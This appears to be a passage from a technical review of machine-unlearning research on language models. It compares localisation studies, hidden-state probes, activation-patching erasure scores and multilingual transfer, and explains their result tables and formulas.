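All four changes are large and go in the predicted direction, but the rewrites also changed how much information the prompts contain. In one example, a sentence about Hermione casting a spell to protect her friends was rewritten to name the spell, two of the friends, the place and the battle. In another, four named senators became "several senators". A model can repeat or build on details that appear only in the longer version. The effect of these details is harder to separate out because the judge models' instructions,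 as printed, have them rate how much of a response is factual but don't include the question or the correct answer. A model could therefore score well by avoiding the subject and writing something true about another one.

The high-scoring prompts also started with more factual content than the low-scoring ones (0.37 against 0.13), which is odd if well-connected facts survive gradient ascent less often. Similarly, appeals to authority had the highest average score of the four prompt styles, yet after gradient ascent they drew more factual answers than direct questions did in all eight combinations, by 5 to 17 percentage points. The negative correlation appears only among prompts of the same style.

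The reversal between the two unlearning methods is worth following up because it recurs across models and subjects. However, it is much weaker evidence about causes than the Wikipedia experiment. It also concerns connections among the facts to be forgotten, so we can learn little from it about damage to the facts a developer wants to keep.

### Why ordinary models look alike

ELM's damage curves on RippleBench were nearly identical in the four models that Rinberg and colleagues tested. If a model's entanglement affects the damage, the curves should differ between models.

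The two findings are compatible if the four models are about equally entangled, which is likely. All of them learned mainly from large collections of English text, where the same subjects appear together in the same kinds of documents, and nobody trained them to keep biology separate. One of the four, Zephyr-7B, is also a fine-tuned version of another, Mistral-7B. Wybitul and colleagues had to intervene heavily in training to produce their most separated models. Their three least masked models differed little in separation and had similar trade-offs under weighted gradient ascent.

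This explanation remains untested, because Rinberg and colleagues did not measure entanglement. Ordinary models are also not always so alike. The first version of RMU damaged knowledge of computer security far more in Yi-34B than in Zephyr-7B, though Li and colleagues used different settings for the two runs. Applying the three measures of separation to the RippleBench models would show whether they are equally entangled. Running RippleBench on the six Wikipedia models would be more informative, since it would show whether separation reduces the damage close to the target or mainly far from it.

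## Tests of whether unlearning changes the weights that hold the knowledge

The masked Wikipedia models may have been damaged less because their knowledge of biology was stored in a small set of weights, regardless of what had happened to their hidden states. Wybitul and colleagues treat this localisation as separate from entanglement, and as something other researchers had already tested under controlled conditions. A test of whether unlearning changes the right weights must first establish which weights store a fact, and nobody has a reliable way to do this for knowledge from ordinary training.

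### Finding a fact by disturbing the model

Researchers usually look for a fact by interfering with parts of the model one at a time. Take a prompt asking which team Lionel Messi plays for. Let $a$ be one component's output on this prompt, $a'$ its output when the prompt names another player, and $M$ the probability of the right team. The component's importance is the change in $M$ when $a'$ replaces $a$:

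$$\text{effect} = M(a \to a') - M \;\approx\; (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

Activation patching measures this effect exactly, with one run per component. Attribution patching uses the approximation on the right to estimate the effect for every component at once. Causal tracing works in the other direction. It scrambles the name in the prompt so that the model no longer gives the answer, then restores components one by one to see which bring the answer back.

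Locate-then-edit methods use such results to decide where to change a model. ROME picks a feed-forward layer by causal tracing and changes that layer's second weight matrix so that the prompt leads to a new answer, such as Inter Miami instead of PSG. MEMIT makes many such edits across several layers. AlphaEdit also protects other facts by requiring the weight change $\Delta$ to satisfy $\Delta K = 0$, where the columns of $K$ are the inputs the layer receives for those facts. The layer's output for those inputs then stays the same. This is the linear model's protected update with many retained examples instead of one. For unlearning, the new answer can be a meaningless word.

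Boglioni and colleagues say that using attribution to judge an unlearning edit is circular. If causal tracing picks layer 6 and an unlearning algorithm changes layer 6, the match shows only that the two agree, and causal tracing may be wrong. The paper also cites a finding that attribution picks largely the same neurons for different memorised texts, which makes those neurons a poor candidate for the location of any one text. Other studies it cites found that targeting the weights picked by a localisation method does not make an edit more successful.

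### Planting facts in known weights

LACUNA, which Boglioni and colleagues released in July 2026, avoids the circularity by fixing where the facts will be stored before the model is trained on them. They built it in five steps.

1. Take two open models, OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters and OLMo-3 with 7 billion, and 1,200 profiles of invented people. Each profile includes an email address, a phone number, a birth city and a driver's licence number.
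2. Split the profiles into six groups and give each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. The eligible weights are all those outside the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two layers.
3. Continue pretraining on a mixture of texts. Gradient masking ensures that text about a person updates only the weights of that person's group, while 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text update every weight.
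4. Train small adapters in the last two layers on 150 of the profiles, so that the model learns to answer questions in the right format. These profiles play no part in the later tests.
5. Keep the people whose details the model can recall. Three groups supply the forget set and three the retain set, with 100 people on each side for each type of detail.

Text about a group's members updates only the 5% of weights assigned to that group, so the model must store their details in those weights. A smaller share would have made the target more precise, but neither model memorised enough with 1% or 2%. The effects of masked training were also barely detectable from the weights, with a classifier scoring 0.485 where guessing would score 0.438.

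Localisation precision is the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simple meaning here. Give each weight a score $s$ for how much unlearning changed it. Then

$$\text{precision} = P(s_i > s_j),$$

where $i$ is a random weight from the forget groups' masks, $j$ is a random weight from outside them, and a tie counts as half. Suppose two weights inside the mask changed by 5 and 3 units, and three outside it by 4, 2 and 1. The inside weight changed more in five of the six possible pairs, so the precision is 0.83. An algorithm that changes weights without regard to the mask scores 0.5.

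Boglioni and colleagues tried several versions of $s$. Some measure the size of the change, some measure whether it reverses the earlier change that taught the model the facts, and some compare it with what the same algorithm does to a model without planted facts. The researchers report whichever version gives the highest precision, so their results are more likely to overstate precision than understate it.

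The tests covered SimNPO, a loss that lowers an answer's length-adjusted probability without a reference model, and two localisation-based methods, AlphaEdit and MemFlex. AlphaEdit edited layers 4 to 8, following earlier work on where facts are stored. MemFlex selects the parts of a model where the gradients from forget and retain text differ. For comparison, OracleGrad is given the forget groups' mask and runs gradient difference only on the weights in that mask. The table shows results for email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model, and its recall columns give the percentage of answer tokens that the model still predicts correctly.

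| Method | Recall on forget set | Recall on retain set | Change in MMLU (points) | Localisation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 | 0.915 |

SimNPO made the model forget most of the addresses and keep all the retained details, but when a weight that held the target knowledge was compared with one that didn't, the first changed more only 51.5% of the time. The headline results are for addresses, but each method's precision score hardly varied across both models and all four types of detail. SimNPO scored between 0.512 and 0.516, and OracleGrad between 0.910 and 0.915.

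OracleGrad is guaranteed a high score because it can change only the weights inside the mask. Its score is probably below 1 because some of those weights did not measurably change.

Even SimNPO's slight tendency to change planted weights seems to apply to the retained groups' weights as well as the forget groups'. Boglioni and colleagues also computed a version of the precision score that counts the retained groups' weights as hits. If SimNPO had this tendency only for the forget groups' weights, the score would have fallen. Instead it rose slightly in all eight combinations of model and detail, for example from 0.515 to 0.519 for email addresses in the smaller model. This is roughly as expected if SimNPO changed the weights for forgotten and retained people equally.

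Forget and retain scores can be misleading. In the larger model, SimNPO again kept recall on the retain set at 100%, but the model's MMLU score fell by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of detail. OracleGrad changed the MMLU score by less than two points. Some of this gap may come from tuning, since SimNPO used twice OracleGrad's learning rate. In the smaller model, recall on the retain set was also misleading for MemFlex. It was 98% for email addresses, but the probability of a retained answer averaged only 1.7%, compared with 99.9% under OracleGrad.

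### Scattered storage and later leakage

LACUNA's way of storing facts makes a high score hard to reach. For a weight $W_{ij}$ that carries signal $j$ to output $i$, backpropagation computes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \sum_t \delta_{i,t}\,a_{j,t},$$

where $a_{j,t}$ is the strength of the signal at token $t$ and $\delta_{i,t}$ is how strongly the loss depends on the output. Neither factor depends much on whether that particular weight is in the mask. The masks are random at the level of single weights, so a planted weight and its unplanted neighbour receive similar gradients. If whole neurons held the facts instead, those neurons might respond unusually strongly to the forget text and so receive larger gradients.

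In preliminary tests, Boglioni and colleagues planted facts in whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorised them about as well as facts planted in scattered weights. They used scattered weights for everything else because this assumes nothing about a model's architecture. The scores are therefore good evidence that SimNPO does not single out the planted weights, but weaker evidence about knowledge whose location in the weights is determined by ordinary training.

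The forget and retain sets are also easier to separate than they would be in practice. Some algorithms performed poorly when both sets contained the same type of detail, so Boglioni and colleagues always paired different types, such as licence numbers to forget and email addresses to keep.

To test whether it matters how precisely unlearning targets the weights that hold the knowledge, the researchers tried to bring the forgotten details back. They repeated the question-answering training on a separate group of people the model had memorised, then counted how many of the 100 forgotten people's details appeared at least once in 200 attempts. Many email addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO and fewest after OracleGrad. This fits the idea that changing the weights that hold the knowledge erases it, while changing other weights only hides it.

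For phone and licence numbers, however, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, even though SimNPO's precision was barely above chance. For licence numbers in at least one of the models, the same people's details leaked after both methods, so those details may simply be hard to unlearn. MemFlex had a precision of 0.500, yet the larger model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex was applied. A method evidently does not need high precision to resist this attack, which is mild.

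Another weakness of the comparison is that OracleGrad and SimNPO differ in their loss functions and in how many weights they may change, as well as in where those weights are. OracleGrad's advantage might come from changing only 15% of the eligible weights, regardless of which 15%. Testing this requires running gradient difference on an equally large random set of other weights.

### The right weights against random ones

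*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) had already included such a control in an experiment on TOFU. The experiment used value vectors, the rows of a feed-forward block's second weight matrix. Each is what a single pattern detector adds to the hidden state.

1. Fine-tune a model on the retained authors, using all its weights. This is the retraining reference.
2. Choose a random 10% of the value vectors and train only those on the authors to be forgotten.
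3. Unlearn those authors twice from the resulting model, once by changing only the vectors that learned them and once by changing only a different random 10%.

Each unlearned model was blended with the original in steps of 5%, and retention was plotted against forgetting, both measured by extraction strength. A larger area under this curve means a better trade-off between the two. The table gives averages over five random seeds. In the table, "right" means the vectors in which the model learned about the authors.

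| Algorithm | Llama-3.1-8B, right | Llama-3.1-8B, random | OLMo-2-7B, right | OLMo-2-7B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The right vectors did better in four of these eight comparisons and worse in the other four. Lee and colleagues also compared forget quality at the point where model utility had fallen by 5%, and again found no consistent advantage for either side. None of the 16 differences was close to statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). With five seeds, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it would have shown a large one. At that fixed level of utility, all the models were still far from passing TOFU's test of similarity to the reference, so the experiment only compares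 models whose unlearning was incomplete.

Lee and colleagues considered whether the losses were at fault, because an output loss doesn't determine what the chosen vectors should become. They trained the output of every feed-forward block to match the reference model's. Even then, changing random vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the right ones. They conclude that unlearning does not require one fixed set of weights, and that locality alone does not indicate effective removal.

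Existing localisation methods did no better than chance. Lee and colleagues used three of them, including MemFlex, to pick the top 10% of value vectors in two models fine-tuned on TOFU, then ran NPO on those vectors. All three methods gave a worse trade-off than random vectors in both models. The results changed little when they repeated the test for one of the methods with 5% of the vectors, with RMU instead of NPO, or with individual weights instead of vectors.

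In the random condition, though, the vectors trained on the forgotten authors stay exactly as they were. Any forgetting comes from other vectors that cancel or block their contribution, and returning those other vectors to their original values would restore the knowledge in full. By the usual definition this is suppression, yet it scores as well as changing the target vectors. Lee and colleagues measured the trade-off but did not try to bring the knowledge back with further training, so their result does not show whether changing the target vectors makes forgetting more durable.

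### Editing the layers that look facts up

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) reports that localisation can make unlearning more durable. The paper distinguishes two stages in recalling a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. Early feed-forward layers look the fact up and add it to the hidden states at the athlete's name. Later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing and attribution patching rank components by their effect on the output, which tends to favour the extraction stage.

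To find the lookup layers for a set of 1,567 athletes, Guo and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict each athlete's sport from the hidden states at each layer. They chose the feed-forward blocks in the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For a second, more varied set of facts, they first found the components that act directly on the answer, then traced which feed-forward blocks supply their input.

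One experiment made the models unlearn the sport of every basketball player, changing different components each time. The models then answered the same questions in a multiple-choice format with four sports as options. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Components changed | Basketball players | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching's choice | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
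| Causal tracing's choice | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All feed-forward blocks | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Everything | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

After an edit to components selected with attribution patching, the models never gave the right sport in the original format, but they still picked it from a list 77% of the time. The edit had mostly removed their ability to complete one kind of sentence. Editing the lookup layers instead stopped them from giving the right sport in either format.

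Most of this advantage is over the output-based methods. Training every component already brought multiple-choice accuracy down to 19.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing, with an MMLU score less than two points below the lookup edit's. The random components are a poor control here, because training them made the model forget very little. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for causal tracing, the lookup layers and unrestricted training, and generally reused those settings elsewhere, so the random edit might have worked better with a learning rate tuned for it.

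Editing the lookup layers worked much better in a related task, replacing the sports of 16 or 64 individual athletes with false ones. Those edits carried over to the multiple-choice format, and the models chose the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than after edits elsewhere. The task tests whether a model accepts a false fact as well as whether it loses a true one, so only part of the result bears on unlearning.

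Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half these athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the answers after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. But in their appendix, they describe unrestricted training, edits to all feed-forward blocks and edits to random components as competitive with edits to the lookup layers on this test. Causal tracing therefore looks like an unusually bad way to choose what to edit, but the evidence that the lookup layers are an unusually good choice is much weaker. With the more varied facts, retraining recovered no more than 7% of the answers under any method, so the test could not distinguish between the methods.

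They also report that linear classifiers could identify the old sport from the early hidden states almost perfectly after output-based edits, and least well after lookup edits. This evidence is less independent than it seems, because the lookup layers were chosen using the same kind of classifier, so editing them was likely to affect the classifiers' results. The multiple-choice test was not used to choose the layers.

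Guo and colleagues trained a mask that edits facts in the second collection by switching off individual weights, and limited it to about 6 million weights. When the mask could include weights from anywhere in the model, it switched off 1.3% of those in the extraction heads and only 0.10% of those in the lookup layers. *The Anatomy of an Edit* similarly attributes the new answer after a successful knowledge edit mainly to attention in the middle and later layers.

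### Vectors that encode a concept

In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for knowledge that ordinary training had stored in a single value vector. A value vector has the same length as a hidden state, so the model's final matrix can turn it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens for one vector in layer 20 of Llama-2-7B include "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand".

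Hong and colleagues built the ConceptVectors benchmark by filtering the 352,256 value vectors in each of two language models. They discarded 30% of the vectors with a simple score, had GPT-4 rate how specific the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector were, and reviewed the best candidates by hand. They then added random noise to each vector that passed review and kept it only if the model's answers changed substantially for questions about the concept and stayed similar for other questions. This left 105 concept vectors in Llama-2-7B and 180 in OLMo-7B.

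The table shows how much several unlearning methods changed the vectors in Llama-2-7B that match the unlearned concepts. The second column is the cosine similarity between a vector before and after unlearning, and the third is the overlap between its top tokens before and after. The last two columns measure how much of the wording of the model's original answers remains, where 1 means no change.

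| Method | Similarity of vector | Overlap of top tokens | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| NPO | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| MEMIT, version that spreads out the predictions | 0.964 | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Noise and gradient ascent on the concept vector alone | 0.179 | 0.022 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

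Fine-tuning changed the answers drastically but barely changed the concept vectors, even when NPO could update only the second matrix of each feed-forward block, which contains all the vectors. A similarity of 0.999 means that a vector that strongly promoted Harry Potter words before unlearning still did so afterwards. The similarity alone is weak evidence about whether unlearning targeted particular vectors, because fine-tuning typically makes small changes to very many weights.

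Unlearning instead made the concept vectors less active. On ten concepts, their average activation in response to questions was 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after gradient ascent with a KL penalty and 1.42 after DPO. Two prompts designed to get around the unlearning raised the activation in the gradient ascent model to about 3.1, above the original model's 2.50 without them. They also raised it in the original model, so the effect is not specific to unlearning. Asking in German lowered the activation in all three models. Hong and colleagues suggest that the model partly uses other vectors for the same topic in other languages. If so, a single vector does not hold all of the knowledge.

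Damaging the concept vector changed less than 0.001% of the weights but had a large effect, and it also made the knowledge harder to recover. In Llama-2-7B, this method could keep the score for the forgotten concept at or below 0.05 under the adversarial prompts while keeping scores of 0.7 to 0.8 on other concepts, and no fine-tuning method came close. However, the benchmark contains only concepts for which damaging one vector is known to work, and many concepts may have no such vector.

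The last two columns of the table also show collateral damage. Gradient ascent changed the model's answers about unrelated concepts almost as much as its answers about the target. MEMIT was far more selective, but AlphaEdit, which builds on it, was the least selective method in LACUNA. Differences between the tests help explain this. Hong and colleagues used MEMIT to change an average of 47 facts about each well-known concept, while in LACUNA the people to forget and the people to keep appeared in questions of the same form. Boglioni and colleagues found that the layer inputs for the two groups overlapped heavily, which leaves AlphaEdit little room for a change that affects only one of them.

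### Where the results conflict

The studies agree that fine-tuning can change a model's answers without specifically targeting the weights that hold the knowledge. SimNPO's weight changes had almost no relation to LACUNA's masks, concept vectors survived six fine-tuning methods, and Guo and colleagues' unrestricted mask fell disproportionately on extraction heads. The studies disagree about whether targeting the right weights would help.

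Lee and colleagues' findings seem to contradict LACUNA's. Both groups defined location by planting facts in random parts of a model, though one used whole vectors and the other single weights, so the definition explains less of the difference than the controls and outcomes do. Lee and colleagues held the algorithm and the number of weights constant and measured the retain-forget trade-off, while Boglioni and colleagues let both vary and also measured leakage. Because Lee and colleagues found no benefit from location in their controlled comparison, it is doubtful that OracleGrad retains more because of which weights it changes. Its resistance to leakage could still come from this, since knowledge should be harder to restore when the weights that held it have changed. Running the leakage test on Lee and colleagues' two conditions would settle whether it does.

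The Lee and Guo studies define location differently. Lee and colleagues drew both sets of vectors at random from the entire model, so each set contained roughly a tenth of the vectors in every layer. Their experiment shows that it makes little difference which vectors within those layers an algorithm changes. Guo and colleagues compared different depths and stages of recall, which Lee and colleagues' design holds constant. Both can be right, because the stage at which an edit interrupts recall may affect how widely the forgetting carries over, even if the choice of vectors within a stage does not. In Guo and colleagues' relearning test, random components gave competitive results, which fits this reading.

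ConceptVectors is harder to reconcile with the lookup account. Its vectors in Llama-2-7B lie in layers 12 to 27 of 32, whereas the lookup layers end at layer 8 in the models that Guo and colleagues studied. Hong and colleagues excluded early layers because the vectors there seemed to encode general or grammatical patterns. But their method identifies a vector by the words it promotes, so it can find only vectors whose output is close to the final answer. An early vector might add "plays basketball" to a hidden state in a form that doesn't resemble any word until later layers have processed it. Their method would miss that vector, although linear classifiers would detect the information it added. The two methods may well have found different stages of the same process, though they were also applied to different models and different kinds of fact.

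If a model recalls a fact in several stages, asking which weights hold it may be the wrong question. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, instead locate a fact in a circuit, the set of connections between components that produce the answer. On TOFU, they found that examples that were easy to unlearn used short circuits in the early and middle layers, while hard ones used longer circuits that reached further towards the output. They then built new forget sets from examples whose circuits resembled one type or the other. Averaged over the algorithms they tried, the hard sets scored 14.1 points lower on forgetting than TOFU's standard set, and the models lost slightly more of the knowledge they were meant to keep. Because they had identified the two types of circuit from the results of earlier unlearning runs,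 this shows that difficulty is correlated with the type of circuit, not that the circuit causes it.

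## Evidence from hidden states about what remains

A fact that a model no longer produces may still be present in its hidden states, and a researcher can look for it there without knowing which weights hold it. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from hidden states while the model's own weights stay fixed. For TOFU's invented authors, a linear probe for genre would compute

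$$p(\text{genre} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}),$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state at the end of a question about an author, and training adjusts only $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{b}$.

Suppose an unlearned model replies "I do not know" when asked for Carmen Montenegro's genre, but a probe trained on other authors reads "historical fiction" from the hidden state. One such success could be luck, but if the probe succeeds for most of the authors the model was meant to forget, the information must come from the model's weights, because the questions don't contain it and the probe wasn't trained on those authors. In that case, unlearning has suppressed the facts without removing them. A failed probe is much weaker evidence of removal. The hidden state may contain the fact in a form that the probe can't read, or the weights may store the fact even though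 it doesn't appear in the hidden state for that question.

A probe can read leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could recover linguistic properties that the models' training task never required. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) uses a stricter test, which removes the property from the hidden states and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Without such a test, a successful probe shows that knowledge remains in the model but not that the model would use it.

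A large probe can also learn the answers itself. To check for this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) trains the same kind of probe on random labels. If the probe does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels is poor evidence about the hidden states. For unlearning, another good control is to run the probe on a model retrained without the forget set.

### Two bounds on leakage

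Like a probe, a model's final matrix reads information from hidden states, but it can miss what a probe finds. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains that the two may read the hidden state along different directions. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a theorem about unlearning.

Let $S$ be the sensitive content, such as the answer to a question, and let $\mathbf{v}$ be a direction of length 1 in the space of final hidden states. The position of the hidden state along $\mathbf{v}$, measured from its average, is $\mu_S + \zeta$, where $\mu_S$ depends on the content and $\zeta$ is normally distributed noise with variance $\tau^2$. Suppose that moving one unit along $\mathbf{v}$ changes every logit by the same amount, give or take $\varepsilon$. Softmax ignores a change that all logits share, so only the part of size $\varepsilon$ can affect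 the output. The two bounds are

$$I(S;\ \text{output} \mid \text{text so far}) \leq \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad I(S;\ \mathbf{h}) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. $N$ is the entropy power, which equals the variance if $\mu_S$ is normally distributed. With made-up values of 1 for the variance, 0.25 for $\tau^2$ and 0.01 for $\varepsilon$, the output reveals at most 0.0001 nats about the content, while the hidden state reveals at least 0.80. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the output reveals nothing, but the lower bound for the hidden state stays the same.

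The geometry is sound, but the theorem matters less than the experiments because it only shows that such a gap is possible, and its assumptions fit language models poorly. It assumes that the noise is independent of the preceding text, but a model computes its hidden states deterministically from that text. The second bound falls to zero if $S$ has finitely many possible values, as a genre does. Mutual information can also be high in a model that never learned the fact, because a hidden state usually identifies the question and each question has one right answer.

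### Reading answers from each layer

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer of several unlearned models. They tested these probes, which generate whole answers, on forget-set questions held out from the probes' training.

One question, based on a BBC news article, asks what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Versions of Llama-2-7B unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and SAM (a variant of NPO designed to resist retraining) answered 2004, 2000 and 2001, respectively. For all three, the probe at layer 28 gave the right year, 2005.

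NPO cut the model's recitation score on the news articles from 56.3 to 0.3, yet probes at several layers still recovered much of the text. As in Fan and colleagues' tests, NPO lowered the question-answering score much less, from 63.7 to 41.3. On TOFU, the share of answers that matched the correct ones in meaning fell from 26.7% to between 15.6% and 22.4%, depending on the method, and probes generally found more than the outputs showed. On WMDP's biology questions, models unlearned with gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO revealed almost none of the targeted knowledge in their written answers, but their hidden layers still revealed some of it.

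These comparisons include the original model but not a retrained one. This is a serious gap because each probe scores every token in the vocabulary, which takes about 131 million weights in Llama-2-7B. TOFU also has 20 questions about each author, so a probe may learn things from some questions that help it answer the others. The results are good evidence that unlearned models keep some of the targeted knowledge, but they probably overstate how much.

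### RMU's shallow and deeper parts

A much simpler probe gave the opposite result for RMU. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) shows a model a multiple-choice question and compares the hidden states at the end of each option along a single direction. This direction separates right options from wrong ones on questions the model can answer. RMU lowered the probe's accuracy on Gemma-2-9B from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions the model had never been able to answer. In a model trained to hide its knowledge, the probe's accuracy on the hidden answers was still 0.85.

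Reisizadeh and colleagues, by contrast, found that RMU leaked more under their probes than its multiple-choice scores suggested. A larger probe can detect information that a single direction misses, but it can also add information that the hidden states don't contain. Dingeto claims only that this readout no longer recovers the answers, not that RMU removes the knowledge from the weights.

A 2024 analysis of a released RMU version of Zephyr-7B suggests that the method both hides knowledge and disrupts it. RMU's random vector adds a lot of noise to the hidden states. Removing that noise reversed the shallow part of RMU's effect. The model wrote coherently again and regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP's biology questions and 45% on cybersecurity.

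The loss that remained after removing the noise was 29% in biology and 55% in cybersecurity. One possible cause is that feed-forward units that used to contribute knowledge in hazardous contexts now contribute noise, so removing the noise doesn't restore that knowledge. Preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive. The remaining loss is an upper limit on how much knowledge RMU removed, because it also includes any knowledge that the model still held but could not use.

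### A test of whether the information is usable

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, go beyond reading hidden states. They copy a hidden state from the unlearned model into the original model and measure how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls. Then they do the same with a hidden state from a retrained model. For each layer $\ell$, the degree of erasure is

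$$\frac{\text{fall with the unlearned model's hidden state}}{\text{fall with the retrained model's hidden state}},$$

limited to between 0 and 1. The final score is an average over the layers where the retrained model's hidden state makes a difference, weighted by the size of that difference. A score of 1 means that the unlearned model's hidden states are as unhelpful as those of a model that never saw the fact.

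For one question whose answer is "historical fiction", a model trained with DPO to refuse scored 0.21. Applying the final matrix directly to the intermediate layers gave 0.80, which would suggest that most of the knowledge was gone. Lee and colleagues think unlearning had shifted the hidden states so that this fixed matrix could no longer read them, although the original model's later layers could still use them.

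The table shows scores for one version of Llama-3.2-1B per method, after unlearning 20 TOFU authors. A threshold of 0.77 best separated models trained on those authors from models not trained on them.

| Method | Erasure score |
|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.87 |
| AltPO (trains on plausible alternative answers) | 0.82 |
| SimNPO | 0.74 |
| DPO towards refusal | 0.69 |
| RMU | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.62 |
| Gradient difference | 0.52 |
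| Ordinary training on refusals | 0.25 |

Most of the methods score well above zero but below the threshold, so suppression and removal are better seen as ends of a scale than as the only two outcomes. Training one model on refusals changed little except what it wrote. In that model, yes-or-no questions scored 0.62 and every other question type scored below 0.05.

*TULIP* objects to this kind of test because the model that receives the hidden state already knows the fact, so its later layers may supply the answer. Comparing with a retrained model reduces this problem, since those layers are equally able to supply the answer in both cases. But the test shows what the original model can do with the hidden state, and the unlearned model's own later layers may be unable to do the same.

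### Scattered activations

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, look for knowledge without reading out any particular answer. They take a question about a concept and a copy with the identifying name replaced, then subtract one hidden state from the other:

$$\Delta\mathbf{v}_i = \mathbf{h}(\text{question}_i) - \mathbf{h}(\text{anonymised question}_i).$$

The subtraction is meant to cancel grammar and phrasing and leave what the model associates with the concept. The resulting difference vectors should point in similar directions if the model knows the concept and scatter if it doesn't. Peleg and colleagues call this scattering activation fragmentation. One of their measures averages the vectors within each of ten batches, rescales each average to length 1 and takes the mean squared distance between pairs of averages. This equals $2 - 2\bar{c}$, where $\bar{c}$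 is the average cosine similarity between pairs, so a similarity of 0.9 gives 0.2 and 0.1 gives 1.8.

In all ten models tested, vectors for Harry Potter were less scattered than vectors for TOFU's invented authors, by an average of 1.2 on this measure. However, all the Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world, while the 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five authors. The TOFU vectors might be more scattered simply because the names differ. Repeating the comparison with Star Wars doesn't solve this, since Star Wars is also a single world. A fairer test would compare one famous author with one invented author.

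After gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell to zero, but the scatter hardly changed. RMU changed the scatter more but did not erase the pattern. Peleg and colleagues interpret this as suppression. If the measure mostly reflects the name, though, these results may only show that the model still represents the name consistently.

The link between scatter and recoverable knowledge is also unclear. Across about 45 unlearned models, one kind of attack tended to recover less knowledge from models with more scatter (rank correlation −0.51). For two other kinds of attack, different measures of scatter correlated positively with recovery (0.45 and 0.48). High scatter after unlearning therefore does not show that a model is safe, though low scatter is a reason to investigate further.

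### Forgetting across languages

If a model stores a fact once and expresses it in several languages, removing the fact in one language should remove it in all of them. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, using the TOFU benchmark in five languages. They taught Qwen2.5-7B facts about TOFU's 200 fictional authors in one language, then trained it in the same or another language to refuse questions about two of them. They scored whether its answers still matched the correct ones in meaning.

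Each row of the table gives results for questions in the language the model learned the facts in. The last five columns show the change in score, in points, after unlearning in each language.

| Language of the facts | Score before | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
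| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning worked well when done in the same language as the facts, and usually poorly when done in any other. Transfer was also uneven, since unlearning in English removed 55 points from the Turkish model but unlearning in Turkish removed only 16 from the English one. Xiang and colleagues attribute the pattern to shared scripts, related language families and the amount of each language in pretraining. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) also found that forgetting was mostly language-specific, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French.

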